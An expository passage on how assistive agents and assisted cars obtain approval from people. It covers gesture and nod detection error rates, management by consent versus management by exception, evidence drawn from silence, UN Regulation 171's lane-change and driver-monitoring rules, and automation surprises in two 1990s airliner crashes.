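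A person can also reply by carrying on with a task, which an agent could detect with a camera or from the devices in use. This works if the person's next step depends on their answer. If the agent asks a cook "Ready to whisk the eggs?" and the cook picks up the whisk, that is a yes. But if it offers to turn off the extractor fan and the cook keeps stirring, that isn't an answer, because the cook would have kept stirring either way. The agent also has to recognise the step. Gao and colleagues report that Satori, a system that guides people through tasks such as making coffee, sometimes missed what users had done with their hands and asked for the same confirmation again.

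### How people used Sensible Agent

Lee and colleagues began with a one-hour workshop at Google, where 12 people listed 45 situations in which they would want an agent to offer help. Ten participants suggested replying with hand gestures, five with the head, five with gaze and four with quiet sounds such as a whisper. Three suggested building the reply into whatever they were already doing.

The researchers then showed 40 people pictures and short descriptions of everyday situations, such as shopping in a hurry or reading a menu with friends. Each person responded to 24 situations, making 960 responses. Participants wrote what they wanted the agent to do, and a language model turned this into a multiple-choice question, a yes-or-no question and an icon. In the 937 responses where people wanted help, they preferred multiple choice 42% of the time, yes or no 36% and an icon 22%.

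These preferences changed with the situation. Multiple choice rose to 50% in unfamiliar places, yes or no to 48% under time pressure, and icons to 40% in socially sensitive settings. Across different versions of the same activity, the same person chose one format at least 80% of the time in only 23 of 240 cases. A household setting such as "always ask me yes-or-no questions" would therefore often be wrong, and an agent that accepts only nods and shakes couldn't offer the most popular format.

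In the prototype, a language model examines a picture from the headset's camera and chooses what to suggest and how to ask. The system then enables only the ways to reply that suit the situation. For example, it turns off voice replies in a noisy place. Ten people compared the prototype with a voice assistant that waited for them to make a request. The scenarios included cooking, exercising and riding a bus, some staged and some shown as 360-degree videos.

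| Average result | Voice assistant | Sensible Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Overall task load (0–100) | 43.3 | 20.6 |
| Mental demand (0–100) | 65.0 | 21.1 |
| Time per interaction | 16.4 seconds | 28.5 seconds |
| Usability (0–100) | 76.7 | 81.3 |
| Preference (1–7) | 3.8 | 6.0 |

Sensible Agent felt much easier to use, although the difference in usability was not statistically significant. It took 12 seconds longer, a long time for someone waiting at a red light, because people had to take in a suggestion before responding.

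The lower task load may have little to do with nodding or gesturing, because people had to think of a request and phrase it for the voice assistant, whereas Sensible Agent suggested one. A fairer test of the reply methods would give both groups the same suggestions and have one group answer aloud. Lee and colleagues also note that they did not compare the prototype with a menu that stays in view.

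Six of the ten participants switched to replying with their head or voice when they were holding something, such as a dumbbell or ingredients. Five found that gaze selection interfered with reading, and they looked away on purpose to avoid selecting something by accident.

All ten participants worked at the company that built the prototype and had used augmented-reality headsets before. A researcher told them the context of each scenario and triggered the system at the right moment. The worst possible outcome was an unwanted dish recommendation. The comparison measured effort, time and preference but not how often the system misread a reply, so it can't show whether a nod is safe enough for unlocking a door.

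### When a misread movement becomes a yes

A false acceptance is a "yes" that the system records but the person did not give. Suppose a detector catches 95% of real nods and wrongly reports a nod in 2% of other cases. If an agent makes 1,000 proposals and the person nods only at the 100 they want, the detector records 95 of those nods. It also records 18 nods among the other 900 proposals, so 18 of the 113 recorded approvals, or 16%, are false.

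If the person wants 500 of the 1,000 proposals, the detector records 475 real approvals and 10 false ones, so only 2% are false. In general, the share of false approvals is

f × (1 − w) ÷ (f × (1 − w) + d × w)

Here w is the share of proposals that the person wants, d is the share of real nods that the detector catches, and f is how often it reports a nod that didn't happen. A manufacturer could therefore increase the share of false approvals without changing the sensor if it had the agent make more speculative offers.

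An error rate that is acceptable for clarification can be too high for consent. In the bedroom example, the agent estimated a 65% probability that the speaker meant the purifier. If it asks "Purifier?" and detects a hum, the probability rises to about 99%, assuming the hum detector has the same error rates as the nod detector. That is high enough for choosing between a lamp and a purifier. But the agent's confidence that someone agreed to an action does not amount to consent if they never agreed. A false approval also leaves a record that looks like permission, and the person may later have to convince others that they never nodded.

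Reported accuracy often leaves out false alarms. Gao and colleagues describe a facial-gesture system that correctly classified 91% of gestures, but the researchers had first cut the recordings into separate gestures, so the test couldn't measure how often the system would react to an ordinary smile. Accuracy can also fall in live use. Helios, which recognises hand gestures near a pair of glasses, scored 91% on artificially assembled sequences. When 20 people used it live, it recognised 86% of left swipes but only 54% of double pinches.

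An agent can prevent many false approvals by accepting a reply only in the few seconds after it asks a question. MagFace, described by Gao and colleagues, senses facial and head movements through magnets in the pads of a pair of glasses. Over 14 hours of city cycling, it triggered about four false commands an hour, often because riders had turned their heads to check traffic. If these were spread evenly, a five-second window would contain one about 0.6% of the time. The real figure could be higher, because a cyclist who is asked a question at a junction is likely to turn their head just then.

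### A stronger signal for a weightier action

An agent can make a reply more reliable by requiring two signals, such as two nods. Someone nodding along to music will probably nod again, so in the table half of all false nods lead to a second one. If the detector's mistakes were independent, it would wrongly report two nods in only 0.04% of cases. The last column shows the results of requiring a nod and a button press, where the button registers 98% of real presses and 0.1% of accidental ones, independently of the nod. All these rates are invented.

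| Share of proposals the person wants | False approvals with one nod | With two nods | With a nod and a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 1% | 0.002% |
| 10% | 16% | 9% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 68% | 52% | 0.2% |

A second signal helps most when whatever causes one false signal is unlikely to cause the other. Designers can match the signal to the stakes. One nod is probably enough to dim a lamp if the person accepts about half of such offers. For unlocking the front door, a designer might tolerate no more than one false approval in 1,000. The nod and press would meet that standard if people wanted at least a few percent of the proposals, but two nods would do so only if people wanted more than about nine in ten.

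Experiments support asking for a deliberate first signal. *VergeIO* (2025) describes glasses that let people give commands by shifting their focus between near and far. Six people wore them during everyday activities while researchers measured the percentage of short stretches of sensor data that the system mistook for a command. The rate was 2.43% while eating, 1.45% while walking and talking, and 0.50% while reading. When wearers had to raise their eyebrows first to activate the system, the rate fell to 0.015% or less in all three activities. If the system checked once a second, false commands during a meal would fall from more than one a minute to about one every five and a half hours.

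Combining signals can also create a new kind of mistake. In several designs that Gao and colleagues review, the wearer looks at an object and confirms the choice with a pinch or a ring. People sometimes pinch late, after their eyes have moved on, so the system applies a real approval to the wrong object. GazeHandSync detects late pinches and assigns them to the object the person was looking at before. On recordings from 20 people, it reduced these errors from 12.1% to 5.4%. Another design, for a robot that fetches parts, highlights the chosen part and requires a two-step pinch before the robot moves.

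Stronger signals take more effort, and sometimes the person can't give them. If a cook can't press the button to unlock the door because their hands are covered in dough, the agent shouldn't accept a nod instead. It should leave the door locked until the cook can press the button or say yes aloud.

### Confirming the reply and making refusal easy

Three of the ten people who tried Sensible Agent wanted a small sign that it had registered their reply. Without one, people may repeat a gesture that already worked. In EyeGesener's media player, this would reverse the first command, because the same eye gesture turns a function on and off.

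Feedback also lets people catch a false approval before the agent acts on it. In the example where people want 10% of proposals, suppose they notice and cancel 80% of false approvals. False approvals then fall from 16% to under 4% of the approvals the agent carries out. The feedback has to show what the agent understood, because a beep that means only "reply received" would sound the same after a yes and a no. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence*, recommend giving the wearer enough information to correct a mistake without distracting them from what they are doing. In the bedroom, the clock could show "Purifier off", but someone whose eyes are closed would miss it. A short vibration on the wrist for yes and a long one for no might work better.

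Refusing should be at least as easy as agreeing. Apple's head gestures meet this standard because nodding and shaking your head take about the same effort, as do a thumb up and a thumb down. Selecting an icon by gaze makes refusing harder, because just reading the icon can count as a yes. The five people who looked away on purpose were making an effort to avoid agreeing.

When an action needs a stronger signal, the agent should make it harder to approve but no harder to refuse. For example, unlocking a door could require both a nod and a button press, while a single shake of the head would keep it locked. The agent should not treat conflicting signals as approval. Lee and colleagues give the example of someone who says "no" while nodding unintentionally. Their prototype processes each channel separately, so it cannot weigh one against the other.

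A false "no" is usually a smaller problem than a false "yes", because the person can ask again. But if an agent offers to turn off a hob that someone has left on, a false "no" could be the more dangerous error. If the answer is unclear, the agent should show the question again or use another channel.

### Walking, and people whose movements are harder to read

Evidence from people on the move is limited. The VergeIO glasses made fewer mistakes during a walk and a conversation than during a meal, but only six people took part. Lee and colleagues cite research showing that people take much longer to pinch while walking. RimSense's tests didn't include moving around. In another study in Gao and colleagues' survey, 16 people tried foot, arm, jaw and finger gestures while presenting, folding clothes or carrying bags. Fourteen preferred touching thumb to index finger. A researcher stood in for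 the sensors, so the study shows which gestures people find comfortable but didn't test whether a device can detect them.

Average accuracy can hide poor results for some people. *Conservative Subject Invariant EMG-based Gesture Recognition* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 81% on one set of muscle recordings, but only 35–38% for some individuals. *Deep Neural Networks for Learning Intent from sEMG Signals* (2026) summarises a 2010 experiment in which 20 stroke survivors made six hand movements. Software trained on each person's own signals recognised 71.3% of movements by those with moderate impairments and 37.9% by those with severe ones.

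These people would also face more false approvals. Suppose a detector catches only 60% of someone's real signals and wrongly reports a signal in 10% of other cases. If they want half of the agent's proposals, 14% of their recorded approvals are false, compared with 2% for the person in the earlier example. If they want only a tenth of the proposals, 60% of their recorded approvals are false. Rules meant to prevent accidental approvals can make things worse, because a requirement such as holding a gesture still for a second is easy for most people but may be impossible for someone with a tremor.

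Fitting the system to the person can help a great deal. *Deep Neural Networks for Learning Intent from sEMG Signals* also describes a 2026 test with ten stroke patients, in which software recognised three gestures with 93.6% accuracy if it had first learned from healthy people's signals, and 46% if it hadn't. *MyoGestic* (2024) reports that a participant who had been unable to move their hands since a spinal cord injury 21 years earlier could control four separate hand movements on a screen or device in real time. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), the researchers chose gestures to suit the muscle signals each of two men could still produce, instead of teaching both a standard set. They also recorded new signals every day, starting with a brief calibration. A home agent could use such sessions to estimate each person's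 false-acceptance rate and decide which actions a muscle signal alone may approve.

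## Approval before an action, or a chance to object

Suppose a home agent works out that the bedroom's air purifier could stop at eleven each night. Under management by consent, the agent proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it, so it would show the owner "Turn off the purifier at 11?" Under management by exception, the agent acts unless a person stops it, so it would show "The purifier will turn off at 11" next to a cancel button. If the owner misses the message, the purifier keeps running in the first case and turns off in the second.

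In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation, which differ in how much the machine decides and how much it tells the person. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, a 1999 study of air traffic control, give a version of the list. Here it is applied to the purifier:

| Level | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The owner presses the purifier's button |
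| 2 | Lists all the options | The agent shows every fan speed and timer |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It shows "off" and "quiet" |
| 4 | Suggests one | It suggests "off", and the owner presses the button |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It turns the purifier off after a yes |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto | It turns the purifier off in ten minutes unless someone cancels |
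| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person | It turns the purifier off and shows a message |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person if they ask | It turns the purifier off and keeps a log |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person if it chooses to | It mentions only the changes it rates as important |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It turns the purifier off again whenever the owner turns it on |

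Level 5 is management by consent. Management by exception begins at level 6, where a person can object before the agent acts. At level 7 they can only undo what the agent has done, and at levels 8 and 9 they may never learn that it acted.

In "management by consent", "consent" means approval from whoever supervises the machine, which is narrower than its meaning elsewhere in this subject. At level 5, the person awake in the bedroom could approve turning off the purifier without the agreement of their sleeping partner, who has hay fever.

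### What pilots prefer and what they overlook

In a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred management by consent to both management by exception and full automation, most often citing control as the reason. Their preferences shifted towards management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was not critical.

That shift makes sense as a way to save effort, since a busy pilot has fewer approvals to give. But a pilot who is too busy to approve a plan may also be too busy to notice a bad one and stop it. Low stakes are a much better reason to let the machine go ahead, because a missed mistake then does little harm.

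Management by consent also depends on the person understanding what they approve. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight descents in which air traffic control sent instructions and the aircraft's automation proposed how to carry them out. Every descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction itself had incompatible goals or because the automation carried it out inappropriately.

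The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did particularly badly when the fault lay in how the automation carried out the instruction, and they were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter put this down to poor feedback from the automation and to the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do.

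A household plan could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the owner says "Get the house ready for the night", and the agent proposes to lock the doors, turn off the lights, lower the heating and turn off the purifier. The owner probably checks for the things they had in mind, sees the doors and lights, and says yes without noticing the purifier. If the agent had left out the front door, the owner would have been more likely to notice, because they were looking for it.

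An agent could reduce this problem by separating what the person asked for from what it has added, as in "Doors, lights and heating as usual. Also turn off the purifier?" The pilots were trained professionals, so people at home may read a plan less carefully, although household plans are usually simpler than a descent. Poor feedback explains part of the result, so a clearer display might have helped the pilots catch more conflicts. The study is therefore better evidence for changing how machines ask for approval than for no longer asking.

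### Stepping in too early or too late

Dekker and Woods trace management by exception to writers on factory management, including Frederick Taylor, who recommended in 1911 that managers receive only short summaries with the exceptions pointed out. In the 1990s, aviation planners wanted to apply the idea to air traffic control. Pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, and controllers would step in only when something went wrong.

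Dekker and Woods wanted to know how controllers would decide when to step in. They brought together four working controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher, and showed them a picture of a future radar screen and mock handbook pages with the new rules. In the incident the paper describes in detail, two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft lost its radio, just after its crew had reported starting to climb. Its altitude readings were no longer reliable, and nobody knew whether it would fly to its home airport or land at the nearest suitable one.

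One controller proposed taking control of all the incoming aircraft at once. The others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and might keep aircraft twice as far apart as necessary. Every pilot could instead announce each manoeuvre in advance, but a controller busy with an emergency would have no time to listen. Controlling only the nearest aircraft would leave those behind free to do something unexpected. A general warning would not help much because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. The group agreed on none of these options. One controller then suggested that the pilots could see the aircraft better on their own displays, so the controllers had nothing left to do.

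Dekker and Woods conclude that the role puts a person in a double bind. A controller who steps in early has little evidence of trouble and has to restrict many aircraft because it is unclear which are in danger. If the controller waits, it becomes clear which aircraft are affected, but there is little time left to help them. Experience may not solve this. A near miss encourages people to step in sooner, but they then never find out whether the trouble would have resolved itself, and they may drift back to waiting.

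The study used a still picture and had no time limit, so it shows how experts reason about the choice but not how often they get it wrong. The researchers report the same trade-offs in other simulated incidents, including thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure.

Drivers face a smaller version of the problem. Suppose an assisted car is approaching a parked van at 50 kilometres an hour, and the car usually starts to move over about 40 metres from the van. A driver who takes over before that point may be doing so unnecessarily, but one who waits to see whether the car moves over has less than three seconds to steer around the van.

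According to Dekker and Woods, an alarm doesn't remove the dilemma, because its designer has to choose a threshold, which tends to trigger the alarm too early or too late. They recommend that the machine continuously show how much difficulty it is having, so that the person can look into a problem while it is developing. A heating agent could show that the boiler is working harder than usual to keep the bedroom warm, instead of sounding an alarm when the temperature falls to 15°C. This suits a display that people can check at a glance, but spoken updates would soon annoy the household.

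### When silence is evidence

Under management by exception, the agent treats silence as a reason to go ahead. How good a reason it is depends on whether the person would have spoken up. Let w be the share of the agent's actions that people want, n the chance that a person notices an action in time, and o the chance that someone who notices an unwanted action objects. If people never object to actions they want, Bayes' rule gives

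P(wanted given silence) = w ÷ (w + (1 − w) × (1 − n × o))

Suppose people want 80% of an agent's actions, and someone who notices an unwanted one objects 90% of the time. If everyone notices, silence raises the probability that an action is wanted from 80% to 98%. If half notice, it rises to 88%. If nobody notices, it stays at 80%, because nobody would have objected to an unwanted action either.

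| Share of actions people want | After silence, if everyone notices | If half notice | If nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 65% | 50% |
| 80% | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 95% | 99% | 97% | 95% |

In the bottom row, silence looks like strong evidence even when nobody notices, but the agent's good guesses account for all of that 95%.

For a similar reason, a yes can be weak evidence that someone wants a plan. Suppose people approve every plan they want but reject only 40% of the plans they wouldn't want if they understood them. A yes then raises the probability that the person wants the plan from 80% to 87%, slightly less than silence does when half of people notice the chance to object.

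Silence is stronger evidence of approval when the owner has had more time to object. Suppose the owner checks their phone at random moments, on average once every half hour. They have a 28% chance of seeing a message within ten minutes and an 86% chance within an hour. Silence after ten minutes raises the probability that they want the action from 80% to 84%, and silence after an hour raises it to 95%. A ten-minute veto window is therefore almost useless on a phone, though it might be long enough on a display in front of the person.

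People may also see a message and be unable or unwilling to object. A cook with dough on both hands can read "Turning off the oven in one minute" but not press "Cancel". A guest may think it rude to overrule the host's speaker. In the off-switch game, a robot gains from waiting because the human can judge the plan and stop it. That benefit is lost if the person is asleep or cannot reach the button.

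With n at one half, the two arrangements lead to quite different results over 1,000 proposals, of which people want 800:

| | Management by consent | Management by exception |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted actions carried out | 400 | 800 |
| Unwanted actions carried out | 0 | 110 |
| Replies from people | 400 approvals | 90 objections |

The table's figures hold only if nobody approves an unwanted action by mistake, which the pilots' results make doubtful. On these figures, management by exception produces 400 more wanted actions and 110 more unwanted ones. It is the better choice if an unwanted action does less than about 3.6 times as much harm as a wanted one does good. That is probably true of dimming a hall lamp but surely not of unlocking the front door.

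Doing nothing is sometimes more dangerous than acting. If an agent detects that a hob has been on for three hours and nobody answers its message, it should turn the hob off. Designers therefore need to consider what would happen if nobody saw the message, and let the agent act without a reply only if acting is safer than waiting or a mistake would be trivial.

An agent that learns from silence can also overestimate how often people want its actions. In the example above, people object to 90 of the 1,000 actions. If the agent counts the rest as successes, it will conclude that people want 91% of its actions, when the true figure is 80%. It might then stop sending notices and lose the few objections it still gets. To avoid this, it could ask for explicit approval in a random sample of cases and compare the share of refusals with the share of objections.

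Even when an agent is 98% confident, it is only estimating what someone wants. A housemate's silence counts as permission only if they agreed beforehand that it would, know when the agent is about to act, and can easily object. European data-protection law is stricter and does not accept silence as consent.

Governments treat silence as consent when they adopt international technical standards for vehicles. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum where countries agree on these standards, notifies the participating countries of each new rule or amendment. It enters into force unless a blocking minority objects within six months (European Commission, 2025). Silence is good evidence of consent here because every government receives the notice, has officials whose job is to read it, and knows how to object. Silence is weaker evidence from a driver, who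 may have three seconds to object before the car changes lanes.

### Lane changes in UN Regulation 171

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer a car and control its speed while the driver supervises. It calls them driver control assistance systems. They count as Level 2 on the scale that engineers use for driving automation, which means that the driver remains responsible throughout, whoever or whatever starts a manoeuvre. The original text distinguishes three ways of starting a manoeuvre such as a lane change:

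| Type of manoeuvre | What has to happen first | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-initiated | The driver commands it, without a prompt from the car | The car stays in its lane |
| Driver-confirmed | The car proposes it and the driver agrees | The car stays in its lane |
| System-initiated | The car gives the driver enough notice to react | The car changes lanes |

Driver-confirmed manoeuvres are management by consent, at level 5 of the ten-level list. System-initiated manoeuvres are management by exception, at level 6.

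For a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the car has to show its proposal visually and give the driver enough time to answer. It may propose a manoeuvre only for a justifiable reason, and not if its data show that other road users would have to brake or swerve unreasonably. After the driver agrees, the car has to check that the path is clear and the reason for the manoeuvre still exists. Home agents could also recheck conditions after approval. If an agent proposes at noon to open the bedroom window and the owner approves at two, when it is raining, the agent should leave the window closed.

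Under the original text, the system should give the driver at least three seconds' notice of a manoeuvre it initiates, "where possible". In that time, a car travelling at 110 kilometres an hour covers about 92 metres, and the driver has to notice the message, check the traffic, decide whether the lane change is a good idea and stop it if not. UNECE left the detailed requirements for these manoeuvres blank in 2024. It later voted 41 to 0 to remove the references to them from the original version to prevent misreadings, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

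The regulation also bars a car from starting any manoeuvre if it detects that the driver is disengaged or while it is warning them to pay attention. In the silence formula, this means the car needs some evidence that n is high before it may rely on the driver to step in.

The car monitors the driver's hands and eyes. Above 10 kilometres an hour, the 2024 text sets these latest times for responding to a driver who looks away and doesn't look back:

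| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do by then | Distance covered at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road | 153 m |
| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 244 m |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take control immediately | 397 m |
| 18 seconds | Start bringing the car to a safe stop | 550 m |

After a driver has had both hands off the wheel for five seconds, the car prompts them to put their hands back. It can wait up to ten seconds if it can confirm that the driver isn't looking away. If the driver doesn't respond, the car adds sound or vibration within another ten seconds. Looking at the dashboard doesn't count as looking at the road. A driver who has looked away must look back for long enough, at least 200 milliseconds, to count as attentive again. Manufacturers also have to deal with drivers who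 keep glancing away.

Under these gaze rules, a driver can miss the notice of a system-initiated manoeuvre. The notice has to be visual, but a driver can pass the car's attention check by watching the road, without ever looking at the screen where the notice appears. A sound or a projection on the windscreen would make an attentive driver more likely to know what the car is about to do.

The driver can object by braking, accelerating or steering. Overriding the steering must take no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. Manufacturers have to make the wheel light enough for a quick correction but stiff enough that an accidental nudge doesn't cancel the car's steering. Substantial numbers of pilots in the survey likewise said that overriding automation was too easy, too difficult, or both.

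Under UNECE's rules, if the driver brakes harder than the system, speed control stays off until they take a separate action to restore it. If they press the accelerator, the system resumes speed control afterwards. Braking therefore withdraws the driver's approval of speed control, while accelerating only suspends it. The driver can also switch the whole system off at any time. The system must be off at the start of each journey, so the decision to use it doesn't carry over from the previous one.

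### What changed in 2025 and 2026

UNECE has revised the regulation twice, through the 01 and 02 series of amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), the 01 series is meant to let systems initiate manoeuvres, omit hands-on requests, or both. These amendments entered into force on September 26, 2025, after a six-month period in which countries could object (United Nations, 2025).

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the 02 series goes further by covering system-initiated manoeuvres on roads other than motorways, and during periods when the car doesn't ask for hands on the wheel. It also strengthens driver monitoring. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, says in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that together, these changes will let cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation,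 with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on it everywhere else, including in cities.

| Version | Status in early December 2026 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | In force since September 22, 2024 | Common rules for driver-initiated and driver-confirmed manoeuvres |
| 01 series | In force since September 26, 2025 | System-initiated manoeuvres, fewer hands-on requests |
| 02 series | Adopted in June 2026, not yet in force | System-initiated manoeuvres on more roads and with hands off the wheel |

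UNECE's working group on automated vehicles approved the 02 series in January 2026. The committee of countries that apply UNECE's regulations adopted it in June (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*). The six-month objection period means it can't take effect before late December. Mercedes-Benz expects the harmonised framework to take effect in January 2027 (Ashby, *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving*, 2026). Separate UN rules for fully autonomous vehicles are also due in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, June 2026), but they don't govern cars that rely on a supervising driver.

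Some details are still in dispute. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* describes a debate in May 2026 over a proposed new category, the "highway-like road". China's expert said the category didn't fit China's road classification, and Norway's expert asked what safety benefit it would bring.

Some manufacturers are already using the regulation. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported in November that BMW had gained approval under it for a hands-off system in the iX3, in which the car verifies lane changes by tracking the driver's eyes. A year later, according to Ashby, Mercedes-Benz won the first German approval for assisted driving along an entire route, including lane changes, junctions and traffic lights. Selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich can try it from December 2026.

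The Netherlands has provisionally approved Tesla Assisted Driving, formerly called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Finland recognised that approval in November 2026 (Vimal, 2026, *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system*). EU countries may vote on the system on December 15, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). ETSC had warned in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads based on a single national approval.

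### Whether looking ahead is enough

ETSC's main objection is that a camera can confirm where drivers are looking but not what they are thinking about. UNECE acknowledges in the regulation's introduction that monitoring systems can't directly detect that a driver's mind has wandered.

The distinction matters more when the car acts unless the driver objects. In an invented example, cars propose 1,000 lane changes, 50 of which the drivers would not want if they were paying attention. All the drivers are looking ahead, but one in five is thinking about something else. Attentive drivers catch 90% of their unwanted lane changes, and distracted drivers catch none.

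If the car acts unless the driver objects, it makes 14 unwanted lane changes, 4 that attentive drivers miss and 10 that happen while drivers are distracted. If it waits for a yes and distracted drivers don't answer, it makes only the 4 that attentive drivers miss. It also misses 190 lane changes that drivers would have wanted, but staying behind a lorry for another minute usually does little harm. However, if distracted drivers say yes half the time out of habit, the car makes 9 unwanted lane changes instead of 4. Waiting for a yes is therefore safer mainly if drivers check before they answer, and the experiment with Boeing pilots gives reason to doubt that they always will.

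ETSC's automation specialist, Mütze (2024), sets out its case in more detail in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*. Mütze cites Dunn and colleagues (2021), who found that drivers experienced with assisted driving were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the system on as when driving manually. Reagan and colleagues (2021) found that the longer drivers had used such systems, the more likely they were to disengage from driving, for example by taking both hands off the wheel or handling a phone.

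Drivers may also fail to act on a danger they have seen. Mütze quotes a 2022 report by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, which warns that people who trust a system too much may watch a hazard develop and wait for the car to deal with it. Better eye-tracking wouldn't help, because these drivers have already noticed the hazard. In the silence formula, their inaction lowers o instead of n. If everyone notices but only half of those who see an unwanted action object, silence raises the probability that the action is wanted from 80% to 89%, instead of to 98%.

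According to Mütze, improving these systems could make the problem worse. One study found that users of Tesla's Autopilot did not overtrust it, and suggested that its regular failures kept them alert. A car that almost never fails would give its driver little reason to stay alert. Mütze also thinks it unfair to hold drivers responsible for manoeuvres they didn't start, and would prefer manufacturers to develop Level 3 systems, which take over responsibility under certain conditions.

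The findings on distraction come from before Regulation 171 required cars to monitor drivers' eyes, so they may overstate the problem in newer cars. They also measure only distraction, and a driver who glances at a phone might still stop a bad lane change. Mütze calls the monitoring rules "two steps forward" but objects that they let drivers look away for five seconds, 2.5 times as long as experts consider safe. *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* (Shu, 2026) reports that since July 2026 the EU has also required all new cars to have systems that warn distracted drivers.

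Regulators reply that the driver remains involved, which in UNECE's view makes up for what the car can't handle. ERTICO's *New UN regulation paves the way* says that under the original approach, drivers keep their hands on the wheel, the car checks their gaze, and manufacturers have to make sure that drivers don't overestimate the system. This defence fits the original version better than the 02 series, which lets the car change lanes while the driver's hands are off the wheel.

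Manufacturers had been asking for that freedom for years. Bocharov (2021) listed their requests, including hands-off systems and manoeuvres that the car starts itself. Bocharov also named speeding, short following distances, disengaged drivers and poor judgement as major contributors to accidents. A system that keeps its distance and slows down when the speed limit falls could plausibly prevent some of these accidents. But it could do both without changing lanes unprompted, so the safety argument supports continuous assistance more than system-initiated manoeuvres. Common rules also benefit manufacturers because a car approved in one country can be recognised in others without repeating the tests, according to Robotics and Automation News.

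In January 2026, China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before extending them, and Norway's raised a similar question. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the chair of the responsible task force answered that each revision added new uses and was not meant to fix safety deficiencies. The working group's chair said the regulation was expected to improve safety and invited countries to send data. Norway welcomed the stronger monitoring but still thought the new features might bring assisted driving too close to automated driving.

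The answer didn't include evidence that the earlier versions were safe. UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025), the Spanish edition of the regulation with the 01 series, acknowledges that the rules rest on data from a limited number of vehicles. It provides for continuous review and for collecting more data from cars in use. ETSC wants an independent EU agency to investigate crashes, since manufacturers in the United States already have to report crashes to a national authority.

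Most unwanted lane changes end without a crash, so crash reports alone would not show whether drivers can object in time. Manufacturers could also record how often and how quickly drivers cancel a system-initiated lane change, and whether they had looked at the notice. In a sample of cases, the car could instead ask for confirmation before changing lanes. If drivers refused 5% of lane changes when asked but cancelled only 1% when the car went ahead by itself, that would suggest they were not cancelling many lane changes they didn't want.

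A car could also look for a sign that the driver knows what it is about to do. It might change lanes only if the driver has glanced at the mirror on that side since the notice appeared. A glance would be better evidence than silence, but drivers also check their mirrors out of habit, so the car would sometimes treat a routine glance as agreement.

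## Actions people did not expect, and how to undo them

A driver who misses the on-screen notice of a lane change finds out when the car starts moving sideways. This is an automation surprise, in which an automated system does something its user did not expect or cannot explain. Human-factors researchers, who have studied such surprises mainly among airline pilots, trace them to a gap between what people think the automation will do and what its settings will make it do.

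Unexpected actions have four common causes. People may misunderstand how the system works. The same input may have different effects depending on the system's mode, or setting. The mode may change without anyone intending it. The system may also give too little feedback for anyone to notice what has happened. Two airliner crashes in the 1990s together involved all four causes.

### Strasbourg and Nagoya

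On the evening of January 20, 1992, an Airbus A320 was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. Its pilots set the autopilot's descent with a knob that had two modes, one for an angle in degrees and one for a speed in hundreds of feet a minute. *Airbus A320-111*, an account by the American aviation regulator, the FAA, explains that both numbers appeared in the same window. An angle of 3.3 degrees read "-3.3", and a descent of 3,300 feet a minute read "-33".

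The captain had briefed a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, and a normal descent on this approach was about 800 feet a minute. The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet a minute and hit a mountain about 45 seconds later, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French Commission of Investigation could not establish the reason with certainty. Its *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) called it "quite probable" that the pilots had misunderstood the mode or set the wrong number, and "very improbable" that the control unit had failed.

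The cockpit showed which mode was active, but both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway and did not make the routine checks of height against distance. They had 162 and 61 hours of experience on the A320. The Commission of Investigation judged that the display suited normal flight but gave too little warning to a crew that had made a mistake. Later displays show the same descent speed in full, as "-3300".

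Two years later, on April 26, 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 was flying by hand on the approach to Nagoya, Japan. The Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) describes how he accidentally triggered the lever for a go-around, in which an aircraft breaks off its landing and climbs away. The captain noticed and told him to disengage it. Thirteen seconds after the mistake, both autopilots came on, still in go-around mode. The voice recorder contains no clear sign that either pilot had announced this.

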